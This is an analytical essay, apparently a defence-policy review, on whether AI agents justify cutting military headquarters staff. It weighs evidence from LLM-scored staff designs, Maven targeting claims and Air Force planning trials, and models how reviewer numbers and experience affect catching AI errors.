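Jensen and Strohmeyer assessed the designs with language models rather than trying them on working staffs. They loaded more than 200 texts, including American and Chinese military doctrine, into Donovan, a Scale AI platform. They used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to develop the designs and judge how each would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing. In winter 2024 they held three workshops, each with about ten experienced officers, to discuss the models' output. The officers' views shaped the written assessments, but the models produced the scores, rating each design 90 times.

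| Design | Blockade | Bombardment | Landing | Overall, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

The authors preferred the Adaptive Staff because it scored highest overall and they expected its feedback loops to help it recover when an enemy disrupted its plans. They also saw a case for the Relational Staff early in a blockade, when human restraint might prevent escalation.

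They write in their summary that the Adaptive Staff scored highest in every scenario, but the Relational Staff scored highest in the landing scenario. The Adaptive Staff's three scores also average 4.23, not the 4.39 printed as its overall score. A landing score of about 4.70 would bring the average to 4.39 and would have won that scenario too, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. The Adaptive Staff ranks first overall whether its score is 4.23 or 4.39.

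A bigger problem is that the scores show only that three language models, given the same material, preferred one description of a staff to two others. The statistical tests show that this preference was fairly consistent, but they can't show that the Adaptive Staff would plan better in a war. The researchers also never scored a conventional headquarters, so they had no measured comparison to support their finding that small staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster than larger legacy organizations."

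Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative". Their main recommendation, a sensible one, is several years of war games that test different staff designs against the same threats. They want the CDAO, their sponsor, to run the games and build on a series of experiments that Strohmeyer used to direct there.

### What the officers would have to be able to do

The case for small staffs comes with demanding conditions. Jensen and Strohmeyer say that officers must be able to audit AI agents' recommendations and take control when networks fail. To make auditing possible, they call for training officers in some statistics and computer science and for records that trace how an agent reached its advice. Otherwise, they warn, officers will either trust the software blindly or ignore it. They also want more computing power, backup communications and defences against false data.

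Jonathon Riley, a retired British general, sets a similar limit in his essay for CHACR. He thinks AI could greatly increase a staff's powers as long as it does not replace judgement, especially about whether the enemy has staged something for the software to detect. An article in Military Strategy Magazine also sees a need to reorganise staffs for faster decisions, and imagines a lone officer as the last check on automated decisions.

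Taking control when networks fail may be the hardest condition for a small staff to meet. A team of ten that loses its agents has to do a much larger headquarters' former job by hand, so it will have to work more slowly or leave some of the planning undone. Jensen and Strohmeyer want the military to test how agents perform with poor communications, but they don't set a minimum staff size for planning without agents.

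They also acknowledge that having agents do the planning could leave officers knowing less about an operation, even if the software worked perfectly, because officers learn about an operation through the painful process of planning it.

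## The case for keeping experienced staff

Critics of staff cuts disagree about how much AI has already changed. Some accept smaller headquarters, but want to cut the people who produce information and keep those with the experience to challenge it. A commander who agreed would start choosing posts to remove now. Others think today's tools don't give sufficient reason to reorganise a staff at all, so a commander should keep the staff as it is and find out where the software fails.

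### Cutting producers and sparing challengers

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), a War on the Rocks essay on shrinking headquarters with AI, makes the clearest argument for selective cuts. It proposes starting with data collection and briefing assembly, which take many staff hours but little judgment. Making sense of intelligence and developing courses of action are harder to automate because they need interpretation. But they also involve constant updating and many comparisons, which machines do well, so the officer's job shifts from building the analysis to questioning it.

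This is why they warn against turning automation directly into cuts in posts. Suppose each of four planners spends 30 hours a week collecting information and 10 hours questioning it. If software takes over all the collecting, 40 hours of questioning remain, which one planner could do. But all of that work requires experience, so it matters a great deal which planner stays.

Richards and Arrington also worry that a small staff is brittle, and add that it is easier to deceive. An enemy can feed the software decoys and false signals without hacking it, and a headquarters with few analysts would then quickly process false information. They think China is vulnerable to this kind of deception. Its procurement documents describe AI decision support partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, and weak officers are less likely to catch the software's mistakes.

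The selective position doesn't depend on AI staying bad at planning. Richards and Arrington expect better models to make checking harder, because people are less likely to notice a weak assumption in a more coherent plan.

A former White House and Pentagon staff officer takes a similar view of office work in War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer*. He wants to automate much of it but thinks too much automation would erode critical thinking and leave nobody accountable. He also warns about uneven automation. If an intelligence section updates its estimate every ten minutes and the logistics section takes half a day, the two will often be planning for different situations.

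### Would a budget process spare the right people?

The case for selective cuts depends on who fills the posts, but a budget shows only how many there are. Suppose a section must shrink from 20 posts to 14, and 12 of its staff mostly produce information while eight mostly challenge it. A selective cut takes all six posts from those who produce information. A proportional cut takes two or three from those who challenge it. If the section relies on people volunteering to leave, it could lose more of the staff who challenge information, because experienced people are often closest to retirement.

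The American cuts of 2025 give little reason to expect selective cuts, since the Pentagon relied mainly on voluntary departures and a hiring freeze. Senior officers also cost more than junior ones, so a manager who has to save a fixed sum can make fewer cuts by removing the people Richards and Arrington want to keep. Even protecting a post doesn't guarantee that anyone will fill it, as the vacancies in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office show.

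A selective cut could work if a headquarters first recorded what each post does and how much experience it needs. The workload analysis that federal law requires for civilian cuts would be a natural place to start. Richards and Arrington propose trying their design in a pilot headquarters first, which would at least require someone to compile this record.

### Where the next challengers would learn

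Even a well-chosen cut might work for only one generation. The remaining majors and colonels would have learned by building estimates themselves, so the smaller staff could perform well for years. A shortage of experienced planners would appear when they left and the army had to replace them with officers whose jobs had never included building estimates.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI gradually reduces the practice through which commanders develop intuition. They start from *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. Besides automation bias, they worry about "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and loses the variety of thinking that could reveal a shared mistake. Their case is theoretical, but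 it raises another problem for small staffs, because two reviewers who learned from the same software may miss the same things.

Junior staff can still learn while using software. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) describes an example from late 2020, when the British Army's 8 Engineer Brigade helped Liverpool run mass Covid testing. A captain and a staff sergeant, both in their twenties, worked out where to put the testing sites. The brigade had put its first sites wherever it could quickly get access. By combining health, population and waste-water data, the two found that these sites favoured affluent areas, while infection was concentrated in poorer ones. They also found that straight-line distances were misleading, because people have to walk along streets.

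The two soldiers had digital maps and dashboards, but they still had to build the estimate and find out why it was wrong. That may be the part of production work that teaches people to challenge estimates. This is one small case from a public-health operation, so it isn't enough to establish how planners learn. But it suggests that an army could automate much of the work in a junior post and keep its training value, as long as someone still filled the post.

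### What Wilcox and Metcalf say language models lack

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) work at the US Army War College, which educates senior officers. In *AI Command and Staff*, they accept that staffs need to spread out and decide faster, but they don't think AI agents are yet a sound basis for a major reorganisation.

Critics of the cuts argue that plans for agent-run staffs assume that large language models are suitable for planning campaigns and strategy, and that agents built solely on these models can handle both the science of control and the art of command. In Army doctrine, the science of control covers the systems and procedures that help a commander manage a force, while the art of command is the creative use of authority, which draws on judgment and experience.

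Experiments with staff officers from US Army North, the Army's headquarters for North America, led them to doubt both premises. They list three weaknesses from that work and add a fourth from their own reasoning about logic:

- Models could not calculate reliably, which matters when a plan depends on fuel or ammunition.
- They lacked real geospatial reasoning, so a plan could look sensible and still not fit the ground.
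- They had no reliable memory beyond the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Over a long campaign, a model could lose track of an early assumption.
- They could not reason abductively, which Wilcox and Metcalf define as drawing inferences about a problem that has no precedent.

An AI agent makes such weaknesses worse because it carries out a series of steps, and an early mistake affects the later ones. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and nobody catches its mistakes, it will get all ten steps of a ten-step task right only about 60 per cent of the time.

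Some of this list probably no longer applies to newer models. The War College's July 2025 war games used GPT-4o, which was already an old model by the time the article appeared, and Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the technology has since advanced. The point about calculation is the most outdated, because current models are much better at mathematics and can write and run code to do the sums. Longer context windows and stored records have eased the memory problem, though a model can still overlook something in a long file. Geospatial reasoning is harder to judge, but a planning system can pass a route to mapping software, so the objection applies mainly to agents that consist only of a language model.

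Wilcox and Metcalf's most ambitious argument, about abduction, is that models are designed to predict from past examples and so cannot cope with the unprecedented. This is hard to defend as an absolute rule now that newer models do far better on unfamiliar problems. War is still a harder test than most, because the enemy is trying to make past experience misleading. In their example, an exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack, neither the model nor the students brought up Taiwan. The experienced facilitator noticed the omission, which is better evidence for keeping experienced people than for a permanent limit on machines.

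Wilcox and Metcalf's strongest point is that a staff officer has to brief the plan and answer for it, however capable the models are. They therefore want planners to think about a problem before consulting the software, and to stop using it if they no longer understand the plan. They also want training exercises that push the models until the models fail. They don't object to using AI, and they disclose that they used ChatGPT and Gemini to refine the article.

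The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, partly supports their caution. It found that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools greatly increased the speed and scale of airstrikes in Iran but did not change how America fights. This is a much stronger argument against rebuilding a whole headquarters around AI agents than against selective cuts, because processing data is the work that Richards and Arrington want to take from people.

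Wilcox and Metcalf also don't address the Army's argument that its staffs were too big. Showing that AI cannot yet justify a reorganisation doesn't show that the old staff was the right size. Their objection is to present tools, so it will weaken as the tools improve unless they say what a tool would have to do to satisfy them.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) offers a reason to think that people will matter more as AI improves. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. For a division that wants to cross a river, the data might include the condition of a bridge and the fuel on hand. The prediction might be that the division can cross in six hours and will lose some vehicles. Judgment is deciding whether the crossing is worth those losses, and action is giving the order.

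Machine learning reduces the work needed to make predictions. When one part of a decision takes less work, people do more of it, and the parts that go with it, such as judgment, become more valuable. If a staff could once prepare three courses of action in a day and can now prepare 30, and an officer needs 20 minutes to judge each one, judging them all takes ten hours instead of one. The staff could review only the software's top three, but someone would still have to choose the criteria for ranking all 30.

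AI makes both data and judgment more valuable, and in war both may be scarce. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide. A delivery company, for example, can rely on stable roads and on customers who want their parcels to arrive, while a headquarters has an opponent who destroys the roads and sends false information.

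In an abstract reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that armed forces that adopt AI will tend to become more complex, because they have to manage data and judgment across many kinds of decision. Their enemies will also have more reason to attack that data and judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay's earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), describes human judgment as both an organisational strength and a strategic liability.

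The theory supports keeping people with good judgment, but it doesn't determine how many. If judgment becomes more valuable, an army might want more people who have it, or a few very good ones with excellent software. Jensen and Strohmeyer could accept the whole argument, since they also say that small staffs need deeper expertise.

The theory also predates the chatbots that staffs now use, which can compare options and recommend one with reasons, as well as predict. This blurs the line between prediction and judgment in practice, because a ranked list already reflects some view of what matters. A model can suggest how many vehicles are worth losing for a faster crossing, but a commander is still responsible for accepting those losses.

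### Why headquarters that use more data have tended to grow

In *The Twenty-First Century General* (2018), Anthony King, a sociologist of war at the University of Exeter, attributes the size of modern headquarters to what commanders have to coordinate. In the First World War, a division on the western front held less than three kilometres of line, and its general could make most of the decisions with a very small staff. In 2003 the 1st Marine Division was fighting along 90 miles of road as it advanced on Baghdad. Commanders now also have to coordinate cyber, information and political activity with troop movements, so they share decisions with deputies, subordinates and a larger staff.

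A headquarters that is too small can limit an operation. Times Higher Education's review of King's 2019 book *Command* reports his view that brigade headquarters could coordinate aircraft, artillery and missiles but were too small to also handle information operations and local politics, or to sustain a long campaign. Armies returned to the larger division headquarters partly for that reason.

The 18th Airborne Corps, which helped Ukraine find Russian targets in 2022, added new roles to use AI. It appointed a civilian chief technology officer and set up a data cell of civilian and military specialists. King found that the corps still lacked the expertise to organise all the data and write the algorithms, so it relied on Palantir.

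This complicates Probasco's finding that a small targeting cell in the same corps's exercises could match a far larger one from the Iraq war, because a cell can shrink while the organisation around it gains engineers, data specialists and contractors. King gives no staff totals from before and after, so his account doesn't prove that the corps headquarters grew overall. But it shows that a fair count of the posts AI saves has to include the people who keep the AI running, whoever employs them.

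Jensen accepts much of this history but thinks AI agents can now do the coordinating. King (2025), in *AI, Automation, and War*, is more doubtful about how far AI will go, and expects armed forces to use it mainly to process data, not to replace commanders. This history alone doesn't show who is right, because staffs grew before there were tools that could draft plans. King also reports complaints that collective command is slow and bureaucratic, so some of the growth may have been unnecessary.

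One example supports having fewer approvals. King (2019), in *Command in the Twenty-First Century*, quotes General Stanley McChrystal, who led American special operations forces in Iraq and was regularly woken to approve strikes. Unless he had followed the target the night before, he knew only what an officer had just told him, and he came to see his approval as a rubber stamp. His rank and experience did not help much without knowledge of the case. If AI agents do all the work leading up to a decision, an experienced reviewer could end up in the same position.

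### Three disputed facts

For all the ground they share, the reformers and their critics part over three matters of fact.

Writers disagree about how much work AI saves after subtracting the time people spend preparing its data and checking its results. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect AI agents to take over most routine staff work, while Richards and Arrington expect savings mainly in producing information. Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that agents can yet do long planning tasks reliably, and King's evidence suggests that some of the work moves to engineers and contractors.

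Writers on AI-assisted planning disagree about whether a reviewer can reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on the AI's output and have it taken seriously. Jensen and Strohmeyer think training and good records would let a small team audit its AI agents. Richards and Arrington would trust only experienced officers to do it, and Wilcox and Metcalf fear that a machine's first proposal can dominate a whole team's thinking.

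How quickly an army could rebuild a planning staff gets the least attention, although it determines how much damage a mistaken cut would do. An army that could restore its staff in a few months could cut deeply, watch what happened and reverse course. But Wilcox and Metcalf suggest that the lost judgment takes a career to build, and an army might not find out that it had cut too far until a war had started, when it would have too little time to rebuild.

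## Whether AI absorbs the work of the posts that are cut

Cutting posts because of AI makes sense if the software does the departing staff's work to the same standard, without shifting it to people elsewhere. Most of the public evidence that it can comes from three results: a targeting cell of 20 people that matched a cell of 2,000, software that outperformed military personnel at planning in a trial, and the pace of American strikes on Iran in 2026. All three suggest software makes some staff work much faster, but none involved a headquarters that removed posts and then checked what happened to the work.

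### Twenty people against two thousand

The claim about the 18th Airborne Corps comes from one paragraph in Probasco's 2024 study. Her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. They were studying how the Army and its suppliers had built Maven, and wrote that the details of the system and its use were not their focus.

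Probasco writes that the corps showed it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, but she does not define performance. It could mean the number of targets handled in a day, the time from detection to strike, or the share of targets the cell got right. A small cell might do well on one measure and badly on another. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload", which Probasco does not claim.

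The figure of "more than two thousand" is a bigger problem. It probably counts everyone in the Combined Air Operations Center, the headquarters in Saudi Arabia that ran the air war, perhaps with some outside support. The 2003 cell worked inside that center, and Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force account from the war, describes it as a "25-person team". The whole center had 1,966 staff on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the campaign.

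Most of those people had other jobs. Over 30 days the air campaign involved about 1,800 aircraft and 41,404 sorties, including refuelling and transport flights, and the planners managed roughly 1,200 airspace restrictions a day. Time-sensitive targets, which the Air Force defined as leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, accounted for 156 missions. Another 686 missions used the same tools against mobile or otherwise important targets. Together, the two groups averaged 28 missions a day.

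Comparing cell to cell, Maven saved about five people, but this understates the saving because the 25 relied on the rest of the center for intelligence and planning that the software now puts on one screen. The corps also had help from outside its cell, however. At least 21 companies worked on the system, and Palantir's engineers taught soldiers to use it during exercises and supported the corps on deployments abroad. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency keeps an average of 80 to 100 people at each combatant command, and as many as 130 at the busiest, according to a conversation with its director published by the Council on Foreign Relations. They do many jobs besides supporting Maven, so adding them all to the 20 would overcount, and nobody has published how much of their time goes into targeting.

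An exercise is also easier than a war. The 2003 cell watched an area of roughly 500 by 700 miles, and someone might phone from the United States to ask for a strike within 45 minutes. Before each strike, the team had to estimate the danger to civilians and look for ways to reduce it, according to *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003). The corps's exercises begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Even in these exercises, soldiers noticed that changes in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. A headquarters that had cut its staff to 20 would still need enough people to carry on when an algorithm was switched off.

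Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps and has since retired, has given a more modest figure. He said on a podcast that the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising a report in The Economist. A tenth of 2,000 people would be 200, ten times Probasco's 20. O'Callaghan added that the system had since improved. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, after an earlier exercise, he said AI had cut the time taken for targeting decisions from as long as five hours to one.

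The same corps has produced claims of fivefold, tenfold and hundredfold gains, each based on a different measure. A commander deciding how many posts to cut would need to know which claim applies to his headquarters.

### The planning trials at Nellis

The Nellis result of 2025 is better documented. It comes from the third of the Air Force's DASH experiments, in which six companies and one in-house team built planning tools for American, Canadian and British operators. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, the software produced courses of action in under a minute, and judges found 97 per cent of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options passed.

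This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The best human team may have scored far above 48 per cent, and the weakest tool far below 97. The Air Force account doesn't give the range of scores for the tools or the human teams, or the number of plans.

Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, described its other limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and put the operators under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, which people often forgot or misremembered.

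The 19 minutes cover the human planners' work, but the software's time of under a minute leaves out the hours people spent preparing the data. The winning company had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a working headquarters, somebody has to do that whenever the situation changes. The test was still reasonable, because the software's better memory is an advantage and staffs do face unfamiliar problems in a crisis.

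An earlier experiment in the series, DASH-2, went less well. In the summer of 2025, AI tools generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the series, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that a tool might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy skies. An operator needs to know the weapon to catch a mistake like that. Claude blamed the two-week development time and expected later versions to do better.

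The official release, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), sounds much more positive. Both accounts could be right, because DASH-2 compared teams of people with teams that combined people and software, and the operators in the combined teams could reject bad options. If they did, the combined teams' accuracy was partly due to the operators' judgment.

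The simulation in the third experiment could not fully include weather, so organisers added it by hand, as events such as airfield closures or delays. The better score in that experiment therefore doesn't show that developers had solved the weather problem.

The most important limit for staffing is that the tools did little of the job. The Air Force's framework divides producing an executable plan into 13 steps, and the tools did one of them, generating courses of action. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole plan would take a little over four hours. Cutting one step to a minute would save 18 minutes, or about 7 per cent. Developers can build tools for the other 12 steps too, and today's models are considerably better than those of 2025. But Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners on its own. First Lieutenant Ashley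 Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point.

### More targets or fewer people

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The size of the increase depends heavily on what people count.

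The longer record doesn't settle whether AI absorbs the work of the posts that are cut. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. In 2003 the coalition hit about 144 aim points a day, excluding close air support and similar battlefield strikes. The daily figure for Iran is about 2.4 times as high, but a single target can contain several aim points, so the increase in targets was probably larger.

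It is also unclear how much of the first day's total was due to AI. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that it "doesn't have to be because of AI". Central Command keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, so its staff had probably done much of the work before the war began. The pace then dropped to an average of about 330 targets a day over the next three days. This average is based on the 96-hour total of 2,000 that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave in a sworn declaration confirmed by Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

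*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate before in its modern history, and that AI seems to have made it possible. The paper may well be right that the old methods could not have kept up.

However much of the gain came from the software, it went into more targets. Officials have described it in terms of targets, munitions and time, not posts saved. Cooper said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). In a report carried by Jewish World Review, Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, described analysts staying on but doing different work, with AI doing the initial screening of data so that they could focus on higher-level analysis and verification.

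Stanley had good reason to emphasise how much AI had achieved. His declaration defended the military's access to Elon Musk's AI systems, which a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centres might affect, according to The Debrief.

Using faster tools to do more work with the same staff is a different reform from using them to do the same work with fewer people. Before Maven, for example, a seven-person team could process about 15 per cent of the footage that drones collected, and the military threw away the rest, according to an account in Breaking Defense (2024). At that rate, watching all of it by hand would have taken about 47 people.

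Suppose seven analysts could cover 15 per cent of the footage, and software now lets them cover all of it. The military can keep all seven and get the work of 40 extra analysts, or it can keep covering 15 per cent with one analyst and cut six posts. Both choices use the same gain in productivity, so a commander who has already used it to watch more footage can't also use it to shrink the team.

If the software failed, the team of seven could go back to watching 15 per cent of the footage, but one person could watch only about 2 per cent.

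Commanders have strong reasons to choose more output. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Commanders with such a backlog will probably use faster tools to clear it first.

The Iran campaign offers one argument for cutting posts. Officials at the geospatial agency say that Maven with language models can support 5,000 targets a day, according to a Hvylya summary of Manson's book. The campaign averaged 342 a day. If software can propose targets much faster than aircraft can hit them, a smaller cell might have kept up with the campaign. That would depend on how many people it takes to check each target properly, which the strike totals don't show.

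### The people who keep the software running

AI also creates work, especially in managing data, and much of this work happens outside the headquarters that uses the tools. O'Callaghan told War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, that AI depends on governing data so that algorithms can use it. Someone has to decide which records are reliable, keep their formats consistent and control who may see them. People also have to label objects in images so that computer-vision models can learn to recognise them. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the geospatial agency was preparing to hire a contractor to do this for Maven.

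Some of the spending moves from staff to the vendor. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the CDAO had awarded Palantir $513 million in 2024 to give more combatant commands access to Maven, and that the Army had bought $795 million of new licences in May 2025. The geospatial agency spent another $28 million. At an illustrative $250,000 a post, the Army's $795 million would fund 3,180 posts for a year, more than the roughly 2,000 its mergers were due to remove.

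The Army would have to subtract the cost of Maven licences from whatever it saves by cutting posts. Maven could still be worth the money, because the licences serve many users and may last for years.

Cutting the people who run the software can also send work back to the staffs that use it. Advana, a Pentagon data platform, began in 2021 as an accounting tool and grew to more than 72,000 users by 2023. Staffs came to use it for logistics, readiness and planning for large wars. In 2025 the CDAO, which runs Advana, lost nearly 60 per cent of its workers, including two top architects and supporting staff, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform*. One official said the department had also cut contracted staff by 80 per cent.

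Promised upgrades fell behind schedule, and the Pentagon put a planned ten-year, $15 billion contract for the platform on hold. Officials told Defense One that commands were starting to keep their data to themselves again. The officials feared that people would go back to handling simple requests through phone calls and emails that take days or weeks, and some said this was already happening in isolated cases. New staff could not easily take over the work, because they would need to know where the department kept its data and how to get each source through security reviews that can take months.

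Staff losses were only one cause. Advana was already struggling to keep up with demand, and the CDAO had paused development in June 2024 to strengthen it. Most of the critics were anonymous. The Pentagon called claims of dysfunction "unfounded", and a person familiar with the contracts attributed the contractor reductions to normal transitions. Still, the case shows a risk that headquarters reformers rarely consider. If a planning staff shrinks because a platform now gathers its data, the remaining planners depend on the people who maintain that platform, and a separate budget decision can cut those people.

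### The work that software has taken over

The evidence that AI can take over staff work is strongest for searching and sorting. Software can screen far more imagery than analysts could watch, and it combines data that people used to move between systems by hand. But much of the drone footage had previously gone unwatched, so using software to screen it does not necessarily make an existing post unnecessary.

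Software is also taking over some of the routine production of reports and slides. Rose, an operations and plans officer at the 18th Airborne Corps, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the tools could keep staff from "grinding on an Excel sheet or a PowerPoint slide" and leave them time to think. That benefit is plausible, but Rose did not claim that the corps needed fewer people.

The Nellis trials show that software can draft courses of action very quickly, and sometimes very well, when people have prepared the data and can reject the bad options. The tools did not produce a complete plan or get other units to agree to one, so the trials don't show that a headquarters could remove its planners.

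There is much less evidence that AI has absorbed the work of coordinating and challenging. RUSI lists estimates of civilian harm among the targeting tasks that AI now helps with or performs, so software is entering this work too. But producing an estimate is different from deciding whether to believe it, and Claude expected that humans would check every plan for the foreseeable future.

The timing of the American cuts is another reason for doubt. In 2025, while the Pentagon was shedding tens of thousands of civilians, its research chief, Emil Michael, said that less than 2 per cent of its workforce used AI in their jobs, according to The War Zone. AI therefore can't have been doing much of the departing employees' work when they left. Its use has grown enormously since then, so it may now be doing some of that work.

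Even where the time savings are real, they may have to be combined across several officers to equal one post. An Army AI agent reportedly cut a reporting task from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. An officer who did that task five times a day would save about an hour and a half, so a section would need five or six such officers to save one eight-hour day. It could then remove one post, provided the others took over the rest of that officer's work, including any checking and coordination the software did not do.

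## Whether fewer and less experienced reviewers can judge independently

After a cut, the remaining staff have to catch the AI's mistakes with fewer colleagues and often less experience. This takes independent judgment, which means being able to reach a conclusion without relying on the AI's output and get others to consider it. A commander can't easily tell whether a headquarters still has this ability, because a reviewer's approval looks the same whether she tested the plan or went along with it.

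### What a reviewer needs

Staff cuts can affect four things a reviewer needs to judge a plan independently: separate information, the skill to build an alternative plan, enough time, and the standing to object.

Suppose the shared map shows a bridge as open because nobody has updated a three-day-old report. Every reviewer who relies on the map will accept a plan that uses the bridge, however carefully they read it. Someone who calls the engineers nearby may learn that the bridge is down. Specialists often have such contacts, or know things that nobody has entered into the system, so a headquarters that cuts them loses information as well as labour. That loss is one risk of the cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff and Israel's Unit 8200.

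Reviewers need skill because an objection is much more useful when it comes with another plan. If the commander has an hour left and a reviewer can say only that a river crossing feels too slow, the commander will probably use the existing plan. A headquarters that shrinks by asking for volunteers to leave may lose the people who could sketch an alternative in that hour.

Time is the easiest of the four to measure. If half the reviewers leave and the number of plans stays the same, each plan gets half the review time.

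A reviewer's standing depends on rank, rules and what the headquarters rewards. A captain who delays a strike to check a target needs a senior officer to back her, and a smaller staff may have fewer senior officers. Good evidence isn't always enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recall that 736 UK sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement because of the Post Office's faulty accounting system. There was substantial evidence against the system, which did not use AI, but people in the organisation found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the system was wrong.

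### How much time each decision would get

Reviewers could quickly run out of time. Army leaders hope that firing units will make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, and the cell that Probasco studied had roughly 20 people. If one such cell had to handle all 1,000 decisions, each would get about 72 seconds of one person's attention.

Each reviewer's time per target would fall to 36 seconds if the cell shrank to ten people, or if two of the 20 had to check each target separately. In practice some of the 20 would be running the software or talking to other units, so reviewers would have even less time.

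The Army's stated hope applied to firing units in general, so a single cell might never face the full 1,000. Many decisions would also be quick dismissals, leaving more time for the hard ones.

Real campaigns have been much slower. American forces struck an average of about 342 targets a day in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. At that pace, 20 people working 12-hour shifts could give each target about 42 minutes of one person's time. Even at the first day's pace of 1,000 targets, they could give each about 14 minutes. A small cell could do a reasonable check of many targets in that time, provided its commander didn't use the software's speed to take on many more.

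### How many reviewers it takes to catch a flaw

The number of reviewers matters too, and another illustration shows how. Suppose each reviewer has a probability p of catching a flaw that is visible to them. Each then misses it with probability 1 − p, and if k reviewers work separately, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. But suppose also that a share c of flaws is invisible to everyone, because they all see the same AI-made picture. The share of all flaws that the whole group misses is then:

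c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^k

The table uses made-up values for p and assumes that 20 per cent of flaws are invisible to everyone, so c = 0.2.

| Reviewers | Chance that each catches a visible flaw | Share of all flaws that the group misses |
|---|---|---|
| Five experienced | 50% | 22.5% |
| Two experienced | 50% | 40% |
| Five novices | 30% | 33% |
| Two novices | 30% | 59% |
| Two outstanding experts | 80% | 23% |

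Cutting five experienced reviewers to two nearly doubles the share of flaws they miss. Two novices would miss 59 per cent, about as many as one experienced reviewer working alone. Two outstanding experts do about as well as five ordinary reviewers, and five novices do better than two experienced reviewers, so experience and numbers can each make up for a lack of the other.

Neither adding reviewers nor choosing more experienced ones helps to find flaws that don't appear on a shared screen. Even 50 experienced reviewers sharing a screen would miss 20 per cent of the flaws. Two experienced reviewers with their own sources would miss only 25 per cent, provided no flaw was invisible to them. That is almost as good as five reviewers who share a screen, so a headquarters that has to shrink should protect its separate sources of information.

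The formula counts every flaw a reviewer spots as fixed. If commanders act on only 60 per cent of an experienced reviewer's warnings, the effective value of p falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and that reviewer is no more useful than a novice whose warnings they always act on. The formula also assumes that reviewers work separately, but staff officers talk to each other and defer to their seniors, so a real group would probably miss more flaws than the formula predicts. Finally, the formula leaves out false alarms, which a larger group would raise more often.

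Hospitals have used an AI model with a flaw that individual reviewers could not see. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors could not notice this pattern because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

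A planning staff has the same problem, because it sees only its own operation. Someone has to compare many results to find a flaw that recurs across headquarters. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office could help, but most of its posts were vacant in early 2026.

### A flawed plan at the Army War College

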